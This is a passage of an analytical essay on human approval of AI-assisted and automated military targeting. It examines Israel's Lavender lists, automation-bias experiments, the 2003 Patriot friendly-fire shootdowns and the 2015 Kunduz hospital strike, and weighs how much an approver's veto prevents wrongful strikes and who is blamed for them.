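The military rejected much of this. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it used no artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it contained a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently and commanders to assess the likely harm to civilians separately for each strike. A few days later, according to UPI (2024), a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

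The claim that the military does not try to predict who is a militant is hard to believe. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that compared people with known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the system was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

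The military's claim about independent examination, by contrast, could be true even if the officers' account is too. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did under pressure to produce targets. Knowing how many names analysts rejected, and why, would help settle the matter, but the military's statement did not include that information.

Later investigators could not settle the question either. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch said it had not been possible to document when and where the military used these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analyst's paper for the London defence institute RUSI, said that nobody outside the military could fully judge the reports without access to its systems, but that the evidence pointed to the military using AI more for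 speed than for accuracy.

The officers also disagreed about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, whereas others said the decision to rely on Lavender came in about the second week and the largest expansion of the lists some weeks after that. By April 2024, sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets this way, partly because of American pressure. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own work. It is reasonable to treat it as credible evidence of how some officers approved junior targets early in the war, but not as a measurement of Israeli practice in general.

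### A simple model of the veto

A little arithmetic shows how much a brief check could achieve. Suppose that software nominates *N* people for attack and that a fraction *e* of the nominations are wrong. The approver's detection rate, *d*, is the fraction of those errors that she notices and refuses. Then:

wrongful strikes stopped = *N* × *e* × *d*

If 10% of 1,000 nominations are wrong, an approver who detects 5% of the errors stops 5 wrongful strikes and lets 95 go ahead. One who detects 60% stops 60 and lets 40 go ahead. These detection rates are illustrative, and nobody has published the real ones for Lavender.

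An approver can also refuse correct nominations. If she refuses a fraction *f* of them, the number refused is *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*. The table adds made-up values for *f* and the time each kind of review would take.

| For 1,000 nominations, 10% of them wrong | Brief approval | Longer review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per nomination | 20 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Detection rate (illustrative) | 5% | 60% |
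| Correct nominations refused (illustrative) | 1% | 5% |
| Wrongful strikes stopped | 5 | 60 |
| Wrongful strikes that go ahead | 95 | 40 |
| Correct nominations refused | 9 | 45 |
| Total reviewing time | under 6 hours | 500 hours |

The longer review takes about 494 more hours and stops 55 more wrongful strikes, which is about nine hours of work for each additional strike stopped. That is very little time to spend to avoid bombing a family because of a second-hand phone, though it looks like a lot in an office that counts its output in targets.

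Refusing strikes is useful only if the approver refuses the right ones. An approver who rejected 60% of nominations at random would also stop 60 wrongful strikes, but would refuse 540 correct nominations, and a tenth of the remaining strikes would still hit the wrong person. The value of a veto therefore depends on the gap between *d* and *f*.

If no strike may go ahead without approval, slower review also limits how many mistakes an army can make in a week, even when the approvers are not very good at spotting them. This effect may matter more than any improvement in the detection rate. Ten people working ten-hour days could approve all 37,000 of Lavender's names in about two days at 20 seconds each, but would need about six months at half an hour each. The head of Unit 8200 had complained about this limit in his book, where he called people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.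 A hundred approvers could give every name half an hour in under three weeks, so careful review of the whole list was a question of staff and priorities.

The model leaves out that a refusal in Gaza did not necessarily mean one strike fewer, because another name was already available. One officer said that when something prevented an attack, "you immediately move on to the next target". If commanders wanted 1,000 strikes regardless, and replaced every refused name with another from the same list, the careful approver would let about 45 wrongful strikes through instead of 40. The difference is small, but it would grow if officers lowered the threshold to find replacements.

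In the model, a strike is also wrongful only if it was aimed at the wrong person. Officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Such a fixed allowance is hard to reconcile with the military's statement that it assesses every strike separately. A perfect identity check would stop 100 of 1,000 strikes, but each of the other 900, aimed at real militants, might still kill a house full of people. One officer said that most of those who died in such attacks were women and children. An approver who can reject a target but has no say over the choice of bomb, the timing or the number of bystanders at risk can prevent only part of the harm.

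### What a check for a man's voice could detect

In this case the detection rate depended more on what the approver checked than on how hard she tried. Checking whether the target is male can reveal an error only when the software has marked a woman. If one wrong name in twenty belonged to a woman, the detection rate would be 5% at best. For men marked by mistake it would be zero, even if the officer listened to the voice for half an hour instead of 20 seconds.

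The army evidently had people who could do better. The 10% figure came from intelligence staff who had checked several hundred names by hand and disagreed with the software about roughly one in ten. They may have made mistakes too, but they could tell at least some wrong names from right ones. The army used their work to estimate Lavender's error rate, then decided that later approvers did not need to repeat the checks. One source explained that even if you don't know that the machine is right in a given case, "you know that statistically it's fine".

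### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Experiments can show whether people keep their own judgement when a machine contradicts it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the two experiments closest to a decision to kill. Both used a simulated drone mission, the first with 135 American undergraduates and the second with 423 adults recruited online.

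Each participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for friendly civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, agreed or disagreed. The participant could change the answer, then chose whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this twelve times. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants that its responses were random.

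The students changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and the online adults did so 67.3% of the time. Almost nobody changed their answer when it agreed. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, and the online adults' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Giving the robot a human face and gestures made little difference. People still changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text.

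These figures are alarming but easy to over-interpret. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model how armed forces identify targets. It tested memory of a briefly shown symbol, so participants had little basis for defending their first answer, and they changed it more often when they were less confident. They were not soldiers, and they never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was useless. They were also more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This is encouraging because a veto works only if the approver keeps answering "civilian" when the machine labels someone "enemy".

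Even so, deference could greatly reduce the share of errors an approver stops. If an approver working alone would spot 70% of the wrong nominations, but dropped her objections as often as the students changed their answers, she would stop only about 29% of the wrong nominations. This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the participants were reluctant to reclassify civilians. But it shows why testing how well people recognise targets by themselves may exaggerate how many errors they will stop once they have seen a machine's assessment.

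Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (published in a journal in 2024), used a far larger sample of about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a plane with some or all of its identifying features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

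People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted people about half the time. If hardly anyone switched after agreement, the rate after disagreement would be nearer 45%. The 23% also combines good switches with bad ones, so it isn't an error rate.

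Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers about 20% of the time on an algorithm's advice. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew a little more, then fell to 16% among those with the most background. People who know a little about AI seem to be overconfident in it until they learn its limits. Participants who had done well during practice also switched less. People followed a well-tested human analyst slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, so replacing the software with a confident colleague would not remove the problem.

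Training may help, then, if it goes beyond a short introduction. Horowitz (2026) has since suggested automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI, but this is a forecast rather than a result. Enthusiasm for AI may also be a risk. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a non-military experiment with real and computer-generated faces, which found that people who viewed AI favourably may be more easily misled by its guidance. An army that picks keen AI users as approvers could therefore be picking the people least likely to object.

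None of these experiments measures the detection rate of a trained officer who has intelligence files, a commander to answer to and a queue of targets. But the results make a high rate implausible when the approver has only a weak impression of her own. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) similarly conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully, which they call "The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop" in their subtitle.

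### When the machine might do better alone

Some critics of mandatory approval think the approver can make things worse. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) argues that if a weapon works better without a person approving each target, safety cannot justify requiring that approval. Her examples include ship defences that must react faster than any sailor could, and groups of drones that share information and change their behaviour too quickly for an operator to follow. She also rejects the argument from dignity, so for her the choice depends on which arrangement works best.

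B., the officer who called himself a stamp of approval, held a version of this view. He said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. An angry or grieving approver may indeed be a worse judge of who is a militant than software is, and Heller makes a similar case for machines in general.

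An approver who can only refuse strikes cannot add a wrongful one to a fixed list. Her mistaken refusals spare real militants, some of whom may go on to kill. Whether she does more good than harm depends on how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed militant, and on how accurate the software already is. With the illustrative figures for the longer review, she stops 60 wrongful strikes and refuses 45 correct nominations, which does more good than harm if killing the wrong man is more than three-quarters as bad as missing the right one. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, the same approver would stop 6 wrongful strikes and refuse about 50 correct nominations. A wrongful strike would then have to be more than eight times as bad as a missed militant for her to do more good than harm. Many people would accept that ratio when the missed target is a junior fighter asleep at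 home, but few would accept it for a missile approaching a ship, where one wrong refusal could kill the crew.

An approver can increase wrongful strikes indirectly, though, if her presence persuades commanders to use the software more freely. Suppose an army without an approver would accept only a list of 1,000 names, 10% of them wrong, but with one it lowers the threshold and accepts 2,000 names, 15% of them wrong. If she detects 5% of the errors, 285 wrongful strikes go ahead instead of 100. These numbers are also invented, but they show how an approver who stops very few errors can do harm even if she never refuses a strike wrongly.

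Davidovic also describes how developers can weaken an approver's judgement while trying to improve it. She imagines a targeting system whose human testers keep rejecting correct nominations because something next to the target looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove that detail from the display. The change looks like a success because the testers now agree with the software more often and are right more often on average, but they are more accurate only because they are less able to disagree. When the object really is a school bus, the approver will not see it.

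There is little evidence that machines are more accurate than people at identifying targets, and some of it is old. In figures reported in 2024, Maven, the US military's system for finding targets in imagery, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that comparison no longer adds much to the case for human approval. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a US military account of an exercise by the Army's V Corps, describes Maven as a "digital spotter" that helps analysts search thousands of hours of surveillance video for enemy vehicles. That speed is valuable, but it doesn't show how often the flagged vehicles are civilian.

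The legal scholar Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can yet properly compare human and machine targeting errors. Armed forces keep much of the data secret, and there are no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, so there is no human benchmark for judging a machine. An accuracy rate also comes from a particular sample and may not hold in a new battle. Many states accept that it remains hard to train software to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, or civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting. Bo adds that most armies combine people with software, so the errors that matter are those of the combination. She thinks errors are even more likely with Lavender-style approval than with autonomous weapons, because of its speed and scale. She offers no figures for this,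 and it would be hard to test.

Her criticism applies equally to people who assume that an approver must help. A fair test would compare the software alone with the software plus a particular kind of approver, on the same targets and in realistic conditions. If the software alone proved better, error-catching would be no reason to require approval for that use. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy is far from enough to show that, because one name in ten is still an error for an approver to find.

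### Why the approver needs evidence of her own

A second check removes many errors only if it uses different evidence from the first. Suppose software is wrong about 100 people in 1,000, and an examiner with separate evidence misses one error in five. Then 20 errors remain. If she relies on the same misleading phone records as the software, she will probably make the same mistakes, and nearly all 100 errors may remain. An examiner who is less accurate than the software overall can still be useful if she makes different mistakes.

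An approver without such evidence has good reason to approve everything. If Lavender is right nine times out of ten, the odds that a man on its list is a militant are nine to one before she checks anything. New evidence should change those odds only to the extent that it is more common among wrong names than right ones, or less common. A male voice is about equally common in both groups, so hearing one during a 20-second check leaves the odds at nine to one. If she learned that the phone had changed hands last month, and this was 18 times as common among wrong names, the odds would fall to one to two, and the man would probably be a civilian. Deference was a mistake in the drone experiments because the advice was random. When a machine is usually right, deferring to it is a mistake only if the approver has, or could easily get, information that the machine lacks.

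The approver's instructions also matter. B. and his colleagues approved a name unless the check gave them a reason not to. The law of war sets the opposite default, requiring attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. It sets no percentage, but if an army required 95% confidence before a strike, a name from a list that is 90% accurate would be rejected by default. The approver would need further evidence in favour of the strike, and more than a male voice, before she could authorise it.

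Separate evidence was especially important in Gaza because the later steps could repeat Lavender's mistakes. If a militant's old phone put an innocent man on the list, tracking the same phone to his house would seem to confirm that he was the target. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable stand-in for a person, particularly in a war, and that common methods of locating phones are not precise enough by themselves for such attacks. The officers describe apparent checks on the score, the voice and the location, but none involved finding out who was now carrying the phone.

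An approver could catch some of Lavender's known errors in seconds if she saw a list of civil defence workers beside the name, or an alert that a phone had a new user. To catch others, somebody would have to watch the house, listen to several calls or ask an analyst who knew the family. An approver with 20 seconds and a relevant second source could do better than one who spends half an hour studying the software's score. The second source has to be current, however. The school that an American missile hit in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had once stood inside a naval compound, but satellite images showed a wall between the two by 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

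## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: whether operators took the blame

American soldiers who operated Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had much the same problem as the officers who approved Lavender's names, because most of what they knew about a target came from the system they were supposed to check. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose radar tracks objects in the sky and whose software classifies them, while soldiers in a control station oversee which ones its missiles attack. Within eleven days, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Investigators published findings on both incidents, which makes the incidents a good test of whether approvers become scapegoats.

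*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Only the semi-automatic mode satisfies a mandatory approval rule. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's later study of how Patriot crews performed.

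### The Tornado

At 2:48 am on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry's findings, reports that a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars. The crew's equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

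The Patriot crew had little chance of discovering the mistake. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might use, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted it. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code as a backup, but the battery didn't have the codes loaded to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace picture.

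Experts disagree about the firing mode. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in semi-autonomous mode and that the operator accepted the software's identification and authorised the launch. Hawley describes the Army's next precaution as a way for batteries to stay in automatic mode, which implies that this battery was already in it. The British board called the battery's operation "autonomous", but meant only that it lacked a proper link to headquarters. The board also described the crew as making a decision and launching a missile, which fits Scharre's account better but doesn't settle the question.

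In either version, the crew could have prevented the launch. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, the crew might have died waiting, and they couldn't tell from the display whether it was a missile or an aircraft.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready". Breaking Defense notes that the second shootdown came after the Army had introduced these measures to put people firmly in control.

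On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over Iraq. In his last e-mail home, according to UPI, he had listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre that coordinated the batteries, and the centre also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too, and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

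The second report was probably much weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley says investigators later attributed the false missile track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second radar may have helped cause the false track it seemed to confirm.

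The tactical director, who was in charge at the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so a launcher that became ready would fire at once. The director either did not know this or had forgotten it. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker then found White's aircraft because there was no ballistic missile to find. In *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of a December 2004 news report, Central Command said only that the centre's staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, and gave no figure in seconds. White's father said that his son saw two missiles take off and tried to evade them, but that they destroyed the plane in less than ten seconds.

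Nobody deliberately approved this strike. The director's order had the effect of approval because the same switch prepared the launcher and released the missile. The Army later fixed this with a feature called Weapon Safe, which lets crews keep their launchers ready but requires them to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). An approval rule needs a similar safeguard, since a person can otherwise authorise a strike while trying to do something else.

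### What the investigators blamed

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Five concerned Patriot: how it classified missiles, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, its isolation from headquarters, and its IFF procedures. The others were the fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment, flight routes planned without regard to where the batteries were, and misleading instructions to aircrew. The board criticised the crew's behaviour but attributed it to their training, which had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

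US Central Command publicly put more emphasis on the British aircraft. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials said that the failure of the Tornado's transponder had led Patriot to misidentify it. They found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was facing charges or discipline. The explanation was rather convenient for the Americans, since it left out most of the Patriot problems on the British list, but it did not scapegoat the crew.

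In the F/A-18 case, Central Command found that soldiers had violated procedures when they brought the launchers to ready, but a spokeswoman told the Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

Hawley writes, however, that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after the launch. He does not say whether the general did so. Central Command's statement suggests not, although a spokeswoman might not have counted an Army reprimand, which is an administrative measure, as discipline. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and a clear example of hindsight bias. If White's father was right about the ten seconds, the board expected the director to realise in that time that the order had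 fired missiles and that everyone was wrong about the target, and then to stop the missiles. The board's recommendation is the closest either case comes to scapegoating.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, blamed systems and practices. Its task force found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence units shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation were also better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the 2003 war. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

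Its figures show why crews could trust the system and still be badly misled by it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake, about one for every 20,000 sorties. That error rate is low, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A soldier who knew how rarely the software mistook an aircraft for a missile could therefore have greatly overestimated the chance that a particular alarm was real.

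### Hawley on training and trust

Hawley thinks the Army had been heading for such accidents for more than a decade. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. For Safeguard, a false alarm was a small risk compared with letting a warhead through. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where its software was too "brittle" to deal reliably with ambiguous objects. The Army therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984.

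That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to control each step of an interception. The Army was very pleased with the automatic mode after the war and, according to Hawley, became complacent. It then staffed the batteries with less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but it had no effect. After the shootdowns he gave it to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war.

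The Army nevertheless asked first about the operators. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ding notes that the resulting study was called the Patriot Vigilance Project. Hawley's team concluded that the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do, although an inquiry that starts with soldiers' attention could easily end by blaming them. The team traced the failures to decisions that developers, software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders had made years before. Ding adds that Raytheon, the main contractor, put off most testing with operators until the design was nearly finished, when it was too late to change much.

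Hawley concludes that an automated system whose crew lacks proper training is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode. The semi-automatic mode required a soldier's consent, but a soldier who had a minute to decide and had been told to trust the software was unlikely to withhold it. Hawley says that the military had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and that "a warm body" at the control station could be enough to meet the requirement.

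It is less clear that better training would have saved the Tornado. Ding doubts it, because even experienced operators would have had very little time to overrule the software and very little information to go on. Kahn and colleagues, who compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air defence system, are somewhat more hopeful. They find that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that efforts to reduce automation bias can work, though accidents still happen when people are under stress. The Army began training crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers changed jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests.

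Scharre finds a better argument for human control in what happened next. The operators missed both errors, but people noticed that something was wrong and could halt the system before it destroyed more aircraft. Shortly after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept repeating the Tornado error until it ran out of missiles. After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the war. According to Hawley, this more or less ended Patriot's part in the fighting, and it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

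A Patriot may have been involved in a more recent accident. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, killing no one. Days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most suspicion fell on a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, though anonymous officials quoted elsewhere blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

### Experiments on responsibility and blame

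*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when a machine narrows their choices. The analysis covered 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The participant then saw six possible responses and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six responses available, or greyed out the ones it considered unsafe so that only four, two or one remained. The available responses always included the right one until the last round, when every response led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on seven-point scales.

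People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups, while people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. The difference was large, with group membership accounting for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers (calculated from the test statistic, H = 98.87). Group membership accounted for about 21% of the variation in whether people felt they had caused the crash, 7% in whether they felt they had understood the situation, and only about 4% in how responsible they considered the AI. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. So as people felt less responsible themselves, they did not shift much of the responsibility onto the AI or the developer.

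Participants with one available action were most like military approvers, because they could only accept or reject the machine's proposal. They rejected it in about 3% of decisions. Accepting was usually correct in this experiment, so the low rate isn't evidence of poor judgement, but it does show how passive the role can become. Faas and colleagues also worry that designers might offer a meaningless second option just to make overseers feel responsible. An armed force could do the same with a "reject" button that approvers don't have time to use.

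The scapegoating objection, however, is about being blamed by other people, which is different from feeling responsible. Older experiments on cars come closer to testing this. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

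Both Patriot cases involved errors by people and machines, so Awad's result would predict that the soldiers got most of the blame. The official investigators did nearly the opposite. They had months to examine technical evidence, whereas the participants in the experiment read a brief scenario about strangers. The investigators also belonged to armed forces with an interest in the findings. The experiments may be a better guide to how a newspaper reader or a juror would react to a bad strike than to how a military board would.

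### Blame with and without control

Wrongful strikes differ in whether the authorities blame the person who made the final decision, and in whether that person had enough time, information and authority to decide otherwise. Neither Patriot shootdown led to confirmed punishment, so the top row of the table contains two other American military cases.

| | Real control | Little real control |
|---|---|---|
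| Blamed | F-16 pilot who bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, 2002 | Officers of the destroyer *John S. McCain*, 2017 (in part) |
| Not blamed | Command centre in the F/A-18 shootdown (in part) | Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado |

The F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, thought he was under fire from the ground. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, he could have taken evasive action and waited at a safe distance for instructions. Instead he closed in and attacked after controllers told him to "hold fire". A general reprimanded and fined him, and the Air Force barred him from flying its aircraft. The American military does sometimes punish people for friendly fire, so a general reluctance to do so can't fully explain why the Patriot soldiers escaped punishment.

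The *McCain* collision is a more plausible military example of Elish's moral crumple zone, although nobody was approving a strike. The destroyer turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its crew had become confused about which station was steering the ship, and federal accident investigators found that the design of its touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely. The officers did have some control, because the captain had chosen to run the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but Ding reports that the officials and organisations responsible for the software were not held accountable.

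The tactical director in the F/A-18 case is harder to classify. The director had the authority to leave the launchers on standby and could have asked which mode the battery was in, and someone broke the launch procedures. But the director also relied on two false reports and a switch with an unexpected second function. If a general did issue the reprimand, this case would belong in the same category as the *McCain*.

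The Patriot record therefore gives little support to the claim that approvers usually take the blame, though it covers only two incidents from one war, and official statements about discipline would not reveal a lost promotion. Operators can also be blamed publicly without being punished. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, finds that "human error" is a common explanation when these systems destroy airliners, and argues that this explanation draws attention away from the automation. But in the Patriot cases, even the official explanations mostly pointed to equipment, training and procedures.

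Nobody else seems to have been held accountable for the shootdowns either. The published summaries mention no official or engineer who faced consequences for the IFF failures that exercises had already revealed, or for ignoring warnings like Hawley's. Ding suggests one reason is that military boards of inquiry usually consist of officers who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, so the boards tend not to examine how a system was designed.

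This is not a responsibility gap, because people had foreseen these failures and others had the power to act on their warnings. But it is a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini's hope that an approver will be an accountability attractor. The Patriot crews were easy to identify and investigators questioned what they had done, but excusing them did not lead to anyone higher up being held to account. Rules that protect approvers from unfair blame would not change that. Investigators would also need the power and a reason to pursue the officials and contractors who had left the crew with a bad display and a minute to decide.

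## The Kunduz hospital strike of 2015: what identifiable decision-makers made possible

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles a target and fires cannon from its side, attacked a building in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour. They had picked it out by eye, whereas the Patriot crews had relied on software to identify their targets. The building was a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), which counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

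People chose the target and started the attack without using an autonomous weapon, which puts the strike at level 1 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, where human control is greatest. Supporters of an approval rule want someone identifiable to answer for every strike, and at Kunduz there were several such people.

### How the crew came to choose the hospital

General John Campbell, who commanded the American forces in Afghanistan, said in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) that the Taliban had taken most of the city by 28 September. The next day MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several American and NATO offices. According to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the hospital's correct location was on the military's no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack.

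On the evening of 2 October, Afghan special forces told their American partners that they would clear several buildings that night. They believed insurgents had occupied one of them, a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service. They asked for air support. The American ground commander, whose men had been fighting for nearly five days and nights, agreed to have an aircraft on standby. He stayed at a police compound from which he could see neither the NDS building nor the hospital.

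The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help other troops in an emergency, so its crew left without the normal briefing or a copy of the no-strike list. Those troops turned out not to need help, and the gunship went to Kunduz instead. On the way its electronics failed, so it could no longer send video and could communicate with headquarters only by voice. Near the city the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them. They moved to an orbit about eight miles from the target area, where some of the aircraft's targeting systems were less accurate.

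The ground commander's air controller gave the crew the right coordinates for the NDS building, but at that distance the fire-control system matched them to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital. It roughly fitted the Afghans' description of the NDS building, and in the dark the crew could see no sign that it was a medical facility.

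The crew could have discovered the mistake when they returned to their normal orbit, because the same coordinates then pointed to the right building. But they had become fixated on the description and aimed at the hospital again, although they had seen no hostile activity there. A minute before firing, they told their headquarters at Bagram that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. Staff at Bagram had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. They believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection.

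The ground commander asked for the attack through his controller. Investigators later found that he had no authority to order it in the circumstances.

The gunship opened fire at 2:08 am. At about 2:20 MSF telephoned an officer at Bagram to say that its hospital was under attack. Headquarters and the special forces commander did not understand what had happened until 2:37. Campbell said the gunship had already stopped firing by then, but CENTCOM later wrote that the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. In either case, the power to abort the strike did not protect the hospital in the quarter of an hour after MSF reported the attack.

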